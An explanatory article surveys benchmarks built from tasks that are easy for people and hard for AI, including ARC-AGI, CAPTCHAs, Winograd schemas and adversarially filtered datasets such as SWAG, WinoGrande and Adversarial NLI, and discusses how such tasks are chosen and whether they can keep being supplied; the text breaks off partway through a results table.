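# Benchmark tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI: how they are chosen and whether the supply can last

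## What it means for a task to be easy for people and hard for AI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI researchers use them to compare systems with one another and with people. As systems improve, most designers make their benchmarks harder by asking for more expertise, such as competition mathematics or doctoral science. A smaller group looks for tasks that ordinary people can do without training but that the best current systems still get wrong. The best-known benchmark of this kind is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle and game tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs.

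In one ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", with no instructions. In the after grids, every clump of one or two same-coloured tiles has turned green, and the bigger clumps have kept their colour. The solver then gets a new before grid and has to draw the matching after grid, with every tile right. This requires treating touching tiles as an object and counting to three. Chollet meant the puzzles to need only core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, space, number and agents that people presumably share without schooling.

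A puzzle from the first version of the test takes a person about 30 seconds on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third version. Ahn, Do and colleagues gave 75 of the first version's puzzles, including the green-clump one, to 260 people in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026). The 220 who worked online took a median of 25 seconds to make their first mark on a puzzle. On average, they solved about 80% of the puzzles they attempted, with three tries at each.

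### Two conditions

A task is human-easy and AI-hard if it meets two conditions at once:

- the human solve rate is at least *h* within time *T*;
- the AI solve rate is at most *a* within budget *B*.

A solve rate is the share of attempts, or of test-takers, that succeed on a task. The budget covers whatever the AI may use up, such as money, computation, or moves in a game. Even with *h* set at 80%, *T* at five minutes, *a* at 10% and *B* at ten dollars, the definition leaves open how to measure each of them, and some of those choices alone can change a task from "easy" to "hard".

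"People can solve this" can reasonably mean that a typical person solves it or that at least one person can. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) collected attempts at all 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from 1,729 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Roughly ten to twelve people tried each puzzle. On the harder half, an average of 47.8% of people solved a puzzle on the first try, 60.2% within two tries and 64.2% within three. Yet 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person, which is more than thirty points above any of those averages. LeGris and colleagues call the averages *performance*, meaning what a paid internet worker typically does at that rate of pay, and the higher figure *competence*, meaning whether anyone can solve the puzzle at all.

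Benchmark designers differ widely on how many people must be able to solve a task. Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), reported that at least one of three high-IQ testers had solved each puzzle. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation required that at least two of ten members of the public finish a whole game. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images, kept a question only if three annotators independently answered it correctly. With panels this small, such admission rules let through more than their wording suggests. If testers succeed independently, a game that only one person in five can finish still passes the two-of-ten rule about 62% of the time. A visual question that four people in five can answer passes the three-of-three rule only about half the time. The ARC-AGI-3 rule guarantees only two solvers, but the foundation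 adds that six or more people solved many of its games, so the typical game is well above the minimum.

How easy a task appears also depends on which people are tested. Ahn and colleagues gave the same 75 puzzles to 40 people from a university job board, with an experimenter watching over a video call, and that group solved 89.5%. The online group solved 80.1%, even after excluding anyone who solved ten puzzles or fewer. In that filtered group, the share of people who succeeded on the first try ranged from 12.3% to 98.4% depending on the puzzle, so the average over the whole set is a poor guide to whether any particular puzzle is easy.

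Published solving times disagree, even though the time limit looks like the simplest of the four. The foundation's figure is 30 seconds, while LeGris and colleagues measured 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on the easier half of the same test. People spent much of that time drawing the answer. When LeGris and colleagues added up only the pauses longer than five seconds, on puzzles that people went on to solve, the thinking time was 1 minute 6 seconds. Researchers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes human trials for the second version in which any look longer than five seconds counted, so a person who looked at a puzzle for six seconds and moved on had failed it.

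On the AI side, "current AI" has to mean a particular model. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested people and models on 85 visual items. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, and there was little overlap between the items that different models solved. The number of tries also matters. Su and colleagues gave each model three tries and credited a question if any was right. On that generous count, the best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, reached 65.6% and the weakest reached 24.0%.

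The format of a task can also affect how hard it is. People see ARC-AGI puzzles as coloured squares, but early evaluations gave language models rows of digits. *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024) expresses doubt that ordinary people, including its writer, could find the patterns from the text alone. Some of the gap between people and machines in those early scores may therefore have come from showing people pictures and giving models numbers.

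A model also rarely works without a harness, the software that passes it observations, stores its notes and sends its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with a few of its public games in mind, then ran Claude Opus 4.6 with and without one of them. The harness raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% both ways. Whether the first game is hard for Opus 4.6 therefore depends on the harness, and a harness that helps a model on one game may not help it on another.

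Spending can change the result nearly as much. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 at about $26 a task, and 87.5% at about $4,560 a task. The more expensive run generated 1,024 sample answers per task, compared with six in the cheaper run. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 a task.

A task that is easy for people usually stays easy, but AI systems improve, so a task can be called hard for AI only as of a given date. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high on it that it no longer separates them. Its tasks are then still easy for people but no longer hard for AI. Scores can also rise because of contamination, which means that test tasks, or very similar ones, were in a model's training data. A correct answer may then owe more to memory than to reasoning. The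 ARC Prize Foundation found a sign of this in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of integers and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, but it does not show that the hidden test puzzles had leaked, because the public puzzles use the same colour code.

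### Four kinds of task

A task can be easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, which gives four kinds of task. Most of the examples below come from *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, where the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws the same table. The egg tray example comes from Su and colleagues, and the multiplication example comes from Erdil (2024), *Moravec's paradox and its implications*.

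| | Easy for current AI | Hard for current AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe; judging how bright an image is | Working out from a photo how many eggs three trays can hold; playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Multiplying ten-digit numbers; searching the web | Predicting stock prices; picking hit songs in advance |

Expert benchmarks draw on the bottom row. At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, Greg Kamradt, the ARC Prize Foundation's president, complained that other benchmarks test "PhD++" skills and called ARC-AGI the only one that makes the opposite choice (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). That was an overstatement, since CAPTCHAs had used the same idea for two decades, but the contrast is fair. Kamradt also said in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, "I don't need to be told that AI is smarter than me".

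There are two arguments for testing AI on tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The first, set out in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, is that the human mind is the only known example of general intelligence, so whatever people do effortlessly and machines cannot do must point to something the machines lack. Chollet goes further and would consider artificial general intelligence to have arrived when nobody can make such tasks any more. The second argument is that these tasks help separate reasoning from knowledge. A model that passes a doctoral chemistry exam may have reasoned well or may have been trained on a great deal of chemistry, and a developer with enough training data can "buy" the score, in ARC Prize's word. Having read more doesn't help anyone solve the green-clump puzzle, so if a model fails it, missing knowledge is an unlikely cause.

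This second argument is the stronger of the two, though it rules out only one explanation. A model may fail a task that is easy for people because it reasons badly, misreads the image, or runs in a poor harness. So Su and colleagues claim only that a wrong answer shows a gap in capability on that task, without specifying the cause.

### Moravec's paradox and the selection objection

The usual explanation for why some tasks are easy for people and hard for AI goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that getting a machine to see and move as well as a one-year-old was very hard, perhaps impossible. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that animals are very good at seeing and moving because natural selection has been improving these abilities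 for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought, in this account, is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and people find it difficult because they have not yet evolved to do it well.

Ege Erdil, writing for the research group Epoch AI, made the argument more precise. The human genome holds around 400 megabytes, while the brain's connections would take up about 100 terabytes at one byte each. Evolution therefore cannot have encoded the connections in the genome, and must have shaped the brain's layout and learning procedure instead. These improvements accumulate in skills that are both very old and valuable for survival. Nearly everyone is also about equally good at such skills, and Erdil thinks this is why they feel easy, because people judge difficulty by how far the best performers outstrip the median. The argument implies that AI should take over a task sooner if the gap between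 the median person and the best, given equal training, is wider.

ARC-AGI fits that prediction better than one might expect. Its puzzles call for reasoning, and people's scores on them vary widely: in the harder half of ARC-AGI-1, a third of the participants in H-ARC solved everything they tried and a sixth solved nothing. By Erdil's measure, AI should have solved the test early, and by December 2024 it was close to saturation. The three people who took *An Exam for Active Observers* scored nearly the same (97.6%, 96.5% and 94.1%), and in mid-2026 models still scored far lower. These two tests were chosen with hindsight, so they are only weak evidence for the prediction.

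In January 2026, Narayanan objected that nobody had ever tested Moravec's paradox, and that the evidence for it is an artefact of which tasks AI researchers find interesting. Researchers find tasks that are easy for both people and AI dull, and they do little serious work on tasks that are hopeless for both. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and anyone who looks only at those will see that whatever is easy for one is hard for the other. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Human and AI difficulty are then uncorrelated, but if you remove the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the correlation among the rest is −1. An earlier blog post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, reached much the same view, that the two kinds of difficulty have little to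 do with each other.

This criticism of the popular slogan seems right, and recent measurements mostly support it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on long computer tasks, sorts the tasks by how long people should need for them. Of the tasks rated hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. Tasks that are harder for people tend to be harder for agents too, which is the reverse of what the slogan predicts. But 44.4% is still a large share of the easy tasks. *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark on understanding other minds, shows a similar pattern. Human agreement and model accuracy roughly match on most kinds of task, but on the perception tasks two human experts agree every time while the average model scores below 30%.

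*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, September 2026) is the most direct test. It compared people with three AI models on 100 small puzzles from five families, using people's response times and the models' counts of reasoning tokens (the chunks of text a model produces while working) as proxies for difficulty. Within a family, the puzzles that were harder for people tended to be harder for the models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, however, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. A commenter on the earlier blog post had guessed at this pattern, arguing that difficulty is not a single scale and that difficulty for people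 and machines could match closely within each kind of problem but differ enormously between kinds.

Some of Moravec's paradox therefore survives as a claim about kinds of task, but it is hard to say how much. Wang and colleagues used only five families, which they chose themselves, and two of the five account for most of the reversal. Narayanan would presumably question that choice. Narayanan also points out that computer vision was the standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012, and that nobody cites it any more. The newer tests count against this objection, because although recognising objects became easy for machines, the best score on the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* is 27.5%.

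The dispute matters less for building a benchmark than for interpreting its scores. A designer needs only enough tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, even if human and AI difficulty don't run in opposite directions across all tasks. But the objection applies fully to how people read the scores, because these designers select such tasks on purpose. Su and colleagues checked that people could answer their questions, then removed the ones that models had already mastered. GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6% describes only the questions that remained, and nobody can use it to calculate how often the model would misread an ordinary photograph.

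## CAPTCHAs and Winograd schemas, 2000 to 2023

Two early projects that tested AI on tasks easy for people differed in how they produced those tasks. Software can generate an unlimited number of CAPTCHAs, the distorted words and picture grids that websites use to keep out automated programs. A few experts wrote Winograd schemas, which are short sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, one at a time by hand.

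### A program that makes the tasks

In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and the next day students at MIT wrote their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) uses the poll to explain why websites need to tell people from machines. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". "Automated" means a program both makes and grades the tests. "Public" means anyone may read the program's code, so only the random numbers used to generate each test are secret.

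Von Ahn and colleagues also gave the idea a formal definition, which has a human side and a machine side:

- a test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of people each pass it with probability greater than β;
- an AI problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program solves it with probability at least δ within time τ, and AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to write.

A CAPTCHA combines the two. People must be able to pass it, and any program that passes more often than some low rate η must be convertible into a solution to the hard problem. If α is 0.95 and β is 0.9, at least 95 people in 100 must pass more than nine times in ten. If η is 0.1, δ is 0.5 and τ is ten seconds, a program that passes more than one time in ten must be convertible into one that reads at least half of all such distorted words, in ten seconds or less each.

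This definition describes human performance more exactly than a single solve rate does. An average of 90% could mean that everyone passes nine times in ten, or that nine people in ten always pass and the tenth never does. Both α and β are needed to tell these cases apart. The second case can occur when a test depends on telling colours apart, because colour-blind people will fail it every time. The definition sets no time limit for people, although von Ahn and colleagues add that a slow CAPTCHA would be useless in practice.

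Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that nobody can prove a test is impossible for machines, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes it. They therefore relied on agreement among AI researchers that a problem is hard, as cryptographers rely on agreement that large numbers are hard to factor. They also conceded that many AI researchers expected every hard problem in the field to be solved eventually.

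A website can widen a small gap between people and programs by repeating the test. If people pass 90% of the time and the best program 10%, requiring two passes in a row cuts the program's rate to 1% but also cuts the human rate to 81%. Requiring two passes out of three works better, because people then succeed 97.2% of the time and the program 2.8%. Von Ahn and colleagues show that enough rounds will make any gap as wide as the designer wants. However, the number of rounds can grow with the inverse square of the gap, so a ten-point gap may take 64 times as many rounds as an eighty-point gap. Once programs pass more often than people, extra rounds increase the programs' advantage.

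### How the gap closed

Distorted text remained hard for programs to read for roughly a decade. *Video CAPTCHAs*, a Google paper proposing a replacement, mentions reports that programs could break the version on Microsoft's Hotmail up to 60% of the time. By 2014 automated tools could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* by Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023). They had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then used on popular websites, and compared the results with the best machine results they could find.

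| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Machines: seconds | Machines: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Tick box (reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Picture grid (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| Picture grid (hCAPTCHA) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Slider (Geetest) | 28–30 | no figure | 5.3 | 96% |
| Rotation and selection games (Arkose) | 18–42 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

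Searles and colleagues conclude that machines can beat people at all these types of CAPTCHA in speed and accuracy. This slightly overstates their evidence, because they found no machine results for the Arkose games, and the machine's time on reCAPTCHA's picture grid falls within the human range. The machine figures also come from separate papers, so people and programs were not tested on the same items.

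The table also makes people look worse than they were. Searles and colleagues did not have an answer key for the distorted text, so they showed each image to three people and measured how often at least two agreed. Ignoring capital letters raises that agreement from 65% to 85% on average, and from 84% to 93% on the simplest images. The 71–85% for the tick box is also the share of participants to whom Google showed only a tick box, so it probably doesn't measure mistakes. Machines still do better than people on distorted text, even on the count most generous to people. On reCAPTCHA's picture grid, the site could no longer separate people from bots by repeating the test. If rounds are independent, requiring ten passes in a row would let through about 20% of the bots and 12% of the people.

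People also found the same CAPTCHAs harder in ordinary use. Half of the 1,000 people in the main study knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs, while the other half thought they were testing forms for creating accounts. The second group took 26.7% longer on average. In a follow-up study, 30% of those who started gave up. Published human scores cover only people who are willing to finish.

Most of the programs behind those machine figures attacked only one type of CAPTCHA. General-purpose models came later. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) used 225 puzzles of 20 types to test agents, which are models that operate a web browser by looking at the page and clicking. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, running OpenAI's o3, solved 40%, and no other model solved more than 25%.

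That lead shrank within a year. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved an older animal-selection puzzle every time. Leading models reached 80–90% on Bingo, where the solver swaps two grid cells to complete a line. By June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) had tested eight agents on ten families of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90% on uncluttered pages, and four models, including Opus 4.6, transcribed every distorted text correctly. On harder versions of five of the families, Opus 4.6 fell to 62%. When the test also checked whether the agent's clicks and drags fitted a proper solution, Opus 4.6's average on eight families fell from 88% to 23.8%. That last drop reflects how the agent handled the page more than whether it could find the answer.

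Designers have found new kinds of CAPTCHA that people pass easily and agents fail. The newest comparison, *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), uses 600 three-second videos of moving dots. A word, an object or a walking figure stands out from the background only because its dots move differently, and a single frame reveals almost nothing. People chose the right answer from six options 99.6% of the time. The best agent scored 16.8%, about the same as guessing (16.7%). Zhang and colleagues also made a version without the background dots, and conclude from it that the camouflage caused most of the difficulty, rather than the browser or the answer format.

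The gap is about as wide as it can be, but it reflects the model and its harness together. The agents worked from screenshots, which are poorly suited to a test about motion, and ran models such as GPT-5.4, which already had a successor. Older kinds of puzzle can also cause trouble. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) cites a case from an Anthropic security report in which one of the company's most powerful models went back and forth over an odd-one-out shape puzzle until time ran out.

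Liu and colleagues addressed the supply problem with software that generates a practically unlimited number of puzzles for most of its 27 families. The agents they tested solved only single-digit percentages of a 519-puzzle sample. But people had to invent the families, and the team kept those that agents failed in trial runs and human testers passed. Generating more puzzles therefore solves only part of the problem, because once a model learns a family, every puzzle in it becomes easy and someone has to invent a new family.

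A CAPTCHA also needs a far lower machine score than a benchmark does. A benchmark is still useful when models score 50%, but Liu and colleagues call a 50% pass rate a critical failure for a CAPTCHA, because a single success can let a bot in. The best model tested in *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) read pictures made of typed characters correctly only 0.16% of the time, but the paper suggests that a CAPTCHA may be worth having even if it no longer tells people from machines, as long as it makes automated visits too expensive.

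### The win-win argument

Von Ahn and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA is useful whether or not anyone breaks it. Websites can use it to tell people from programs until someone breaks it, and whoever does has solved a useful AI problem. The argument appealed to researchers because it meant that spammers trying to break CAPTCHAs would be doing AI research.

The history since then supports only part of it. One reason is that an attacker can get past a CAPTCHA without any advance in AI. Searles and colleagues note that bots often send the puzzles to businesses that pay people to solve them. The website then has no protection, and the AI problem is still unsolved.

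When programs did break CAPTCHAs, they made progress in machine vision. Von Ahn and colleagues described reading slightly distorted text as a long-standing open problem in that field, and it no longer is one. But under the definition, breaking a CAPTCHA guarantees a solution only to one exactly specified problem, with its own set of images and distortions, which may be a small advance. In *MCA-Bench* (2025), for example, a modest vision-language model trained on 20 types of CAPTCHA read distorted words with 98.5% accuracy, against 84% for people. On "classic character" CAPTCHAs, which sound like much the same task, it scored 32% and people scored 92%.

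It also seems that general advances in AI mostly led to CAPTCHAs being solved, rather than the other way around. Liu and colleagues credit convolutional neural networks with defeating distorted text, and later vision models trained on very large datasets with defeating picture grids. Researchers developed both for computer vision in general. The agents of 2026 are general-purpose products that turned out to be able to solve CAPTCHAs. The broken tests are therefore decent evidence that AI had advanced, but weak evidence that work on solving CAPTCHAs was the cause.

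In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) anticipated the problem of narrowness. They considered CAPTCHAs as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. But they could imagine a classifier that learned from an enormous database of distorted digits and did as well as people, which would show little about its intelligence, so they wanted questions that could be about anything.

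### Sentences written by hand

Their best-known question concerns a trophy that "doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". The solver has to say which object "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "small" replaces "big". A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who devised the first example in 1972. The test shows only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random.

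Pairing the sentences is meant to defeat shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun, for instance, gives the same answer for both sentences, so it gets only one of them right, which is no better than chance. To do better, the solver has to use the word that changed. For a person, that means knowing that a thing doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small.

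Levesque and colleagues also required schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning no obvious statistic about a large body of text should reveal the answer. They ruled out a schema in which women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant in one version and carcinogenic in the other. Pills cannot be pregnant, so a program can ignore the rest of the sentence. They also ruled out a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck fixes the schema. In doubtful cases they compared counts of Google results, which they admitted were unreliable.

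The other requirement was that the answer be obvious to an untrained reader ("your Aunt Edna, say"), ideally so obvious that she would not notice the ambiguity. A person was expected to need about 25 minutes for 50 questions. It is hard to meet both requirements. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner," the winner is Bill. But if "jealous" is changed to "pleased," the winner could be either man, so the pair is unusable.

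According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), Davis wrote most of the schemas in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day and consistently writing three in that hour. The published collection eventually reached 150 schemas, and many researchers report scores on a fixed set of 273 sentences taken from it. Over the next decade, nobody found a way to produce proper schemas in bulk, and much larger crowd-written sets such as WinoGrande often broke the original rules.

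A set of this size is big enough to distinguish a person from a program that guesses at random. Kocijan and colleagues calculate that even 100 questions would almost certainly do so. But the set is too small to measure slight improvements, since if ten programs guess at random, the chance that at least one scores above 55% is more than one in three. A fixed set of questions also has to be kept secret, whereas the makers of a CAPTCHA can publish everything except the random numbers. Levesque and colleagues had called the schemas Google-proof because they assumed the answers were not on the web, but the collection itself was on the web.

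The schemas' writers had hoped people would score close to 100%, but in an experiment by David Bender, 407 adults on Mechanical Turk averaged 92%, taking about 15 seconds a question. *Experience and Prediction* (2023) describes these results and adds that people averaged only 45% on some schemas, which is worse than guessing between the two answers. Experts had judged all of these sentences to be obvious. Testing each schema on ordinary readers before accepting it would have caught the bad ones.

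### Defeat without common sense

The challenge was held as a contest only once, at an AI conference in 2016. Six systems attempted 60 pronoun questions, and most of the systems did no better than chance. NYU's web page for the contest, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, gives the top score as 58%, too low for a prize or for the planned second round. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that no system beat chance on the original collection until 2018, when one scored 57.1%. After large language models arrived, a system by Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on the 273 sentences in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% that November, close to Bender's human average.

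Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's three original proposers, accept that this was a defeat, but not that the winning systems had common sense. Part of their case concerns flaws in the questions. Other researchers had found that simple word associations could settle 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. This flaw cannot explain the result, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%.

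Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2021 study that attributed the models' high scores to lax scoring, leftover clues in the questions, and knowledge that had leaked in from the training data. The scores dropped significantly when the researchers corrected for these problems.

Kocijan and colleagues' main argument would hold even if the questions were flawless. People use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, and they write that the challenge's designers were wrong to infer that a machine would have to do the same. A model tuned on pronoun questions may answer the one about the trophy correctly and still fail to use the same fact when planning how to load a box. Models that chose the right answer often could not pick the right explanation for it. The questions also covered a narrow range of subjects, because schemas are so hard to write that nobody could start from a list of subjects and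 write questions for each. Only one question dealt with what people believe about other people's beliefs.

In 2012 the designers wrote that anything answering correctly was very probably doing what, in a person, we would call thinking. They withdrew this claim after machines succeeded, and one could accuse them of moving the goalposts. But the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already raised the objection in February 2011, when he warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Two months later the language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably crack it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

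The defeat doesn't show that machines lacked common sense, either. Kocijan and colleagues based that conclusion mainly on the nonsensical answers that language models still gave in 2022, which are of little use for judging later models. More broadly, they suspected that no large set of small questions of a single type can test common sense, because developers can always train a system on similar questions. They suggested having machines give free-form answers to questions about a long document, or carry out an unfamiliar task from spoken or written instructions, but accepted that such tests would be much harder to grade.

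## Letting models pick the questions, 2018 to 2024

Winograd schemas were slow to write, and even experts left clues in them that a program could use. From 2018, several research groups tried to solve both problems by using a model to help build the test. Their method, adversarial filtering, keeps only the candidate questions that a chosen model gets wrong. People then check what remains. If this works, a designer can produce thousands of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and can make a new batch whenever a better model appears.

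### Wrong answers written by a machine

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 multiple-choice questions built from video captions. The solver reads one caption and the first words of the next, then picks the most plausible of four endings. In one question, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano. In the right ending she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and in a wrong one she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

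The right ending is usually just the rest of the real caption. Wrong endings are harder to come by, because people who invent them fall into habits of length and wording that a program can learn. Zellers and colleagues had a language model write them instead, and chose among them as follows:

1. For each caption, the language model writes 1,023 endings, and nine of these become the current wrong answers.
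2. The program splits the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. On the training part it trains a discriminator, a set of simple classifiers that learn to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the test part, it finds wrong endings that the discriminator detects easily, and swaps two per question for others that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real.
4. It makes a new random split and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the discriminator's accuracy stops falling.
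5. A paid worker sees the real ending mixed with five of the surviving fakes, picks the best and second best, and marks any that are gibberish.

The discriminator's accuracy fell from about 60% to roughly chance. The workers ranked the real ending first or second 74% of the time, and Zellers and colleagues dropped or reworked most of the other questions. The whole set cost $23,000, or about 20 cents a question.

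On a sample of 100 finished questions, a single worker got 82.8% right and a majority vote of five workers got 88%. The best model got 59.2%. Within a few months, before the end of 2018, Google's language model BERT scored over 86%, above the single worker and slightly below the five-worker vote.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, worked out how BERT had done it by training and testing it on damaged versions of the questions. With the first caption hidden, BERT still scored 74.8%. With the context hidden and the words of every ending shuffled, it scored 60.4%, higher than the best earlier model's score on intact questions. So BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine writing. The original discriminator had used only shallow features of style, such as length and common words, and the original language model produced text too poor for a better discriminator to help.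 When the team filtered the old endings again using BERT, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%.

For the new benchmark, they replaced both parts. GPT, OpenAI's first large language model, generated the wrong endings, and the largest version of BERT was the discriminator. They also added how-to articles from the website WikiHow, with two-sentence endings as a compromise on length. A longer ending is more likely to contain something that a person will find absurd, but it is also easier for BERT to detect as fake.

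Before any human checking, people got 60% of the new video questions right, because the filter had picked many "wrong" endings that were reasonable. Over several rounds, workers flagged these endings and the team replaced them, which raised the human score on those questions to 94%. BERT's score rose too, so some of the difficulty had come from bad questions. At release, a majority vote of five people scored 95.6% on the 70,000-question set, and BERT scored 47.3%.

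Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from the models of the time and estimated that reaching the human score would take a billion hours on a single graphics card, unless methods improved. OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four years later. The team had proposed that whenever a model solved the benchmark, researchers should collect another in the same format, using the newest models as generator and filter. The underlying task would count as solved only when this process could no longer produce a benchmark that was hard for models. This is close to Chollet's criterion for artificial general intelligence, applied to one narrow skill.

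### Filtering questions that people wrote

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) applied filtering to Winograd-style sentences. Paid workers wrote about 77,000 sentences in pairs, each built around a word from a random WikiHow article to vary the subjects. Three other workers then tried each question. A question passed if at least two of them chose the intended answer and they agreed that one option was clearly better and that the words next to the gap did not give away the answer. About 53,000 questions (68%) passed.

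A program called AFLite then filtered the questions. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, turned each question into a list of numbers. AFLite trained 64 very simple classifiers on these lists, each on 10,000 randomly chosen questions, and used them to predict the answers to the rest. If at least three quarters of the predictions for a question were right, the question probably contained a clue that required no reasoning. AFLite deleted the 500 most predictable questions and repeated the process until it found fewer than 500 to delete, which left 12,282 questions.

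In one pair of sentences that AFLite removed, a monkey loves the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. "Loved" goes with "exciting" and "ignored" with "dull", so a program can answer correctly by matching words of similar tone, without understanding the situation. The workers had let this pair through. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), a fuller account of AFLite, says the method's main advantage is that it can remove clues researchers don't already know about, which earlier methods could not.

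A majority vote of three people scored 94.0% on WinoGrande, and RoBERTa, the best model, scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 similar questions. By 2021 a system named UNICORN had reached 91.2%. Kocijan and colleagues mention this as another high score achieved without much progress in common sense. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 after seeing only a few examples instead of the full training set, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

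AFLite also often deleted one sentence of a pair and kept the other, leaving the remaining question without the pairing that the original schemas had relied on to defeat shortcuts. Sakaguchi and colleagues counted a third of the final questions as having no partner, and Kocijan and colleagues counted slightly more than half.

### Writing against a live model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected new questions instead of filtering existing ones. They asked workers to write questions while a model answered on the spot. The task is natural language inference: given a passage and a statement, decide whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each worker received a passage and one of the three labels, and wrote a statement to fit. If the model chose a different label, it was apparently wrong. Otherwise, the worker tried again,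 up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

One worker read a news report about a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost, and wrote that the lamppost was stationary. The right label is "definitely correct", since lampposts don't move, but the model labeled the statement "neither".

Two other people checked every apparent success, with a third to break ties, and workers earned a bonus for each confirmed success. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new questions and started again.

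| Round | Model to fool | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Share of apparent errors not confirmed | Average tries per passage | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 38% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | Several copies of RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 51% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | Stronger copies of RoBERTa | 17.5% | 8.6% | 51% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |

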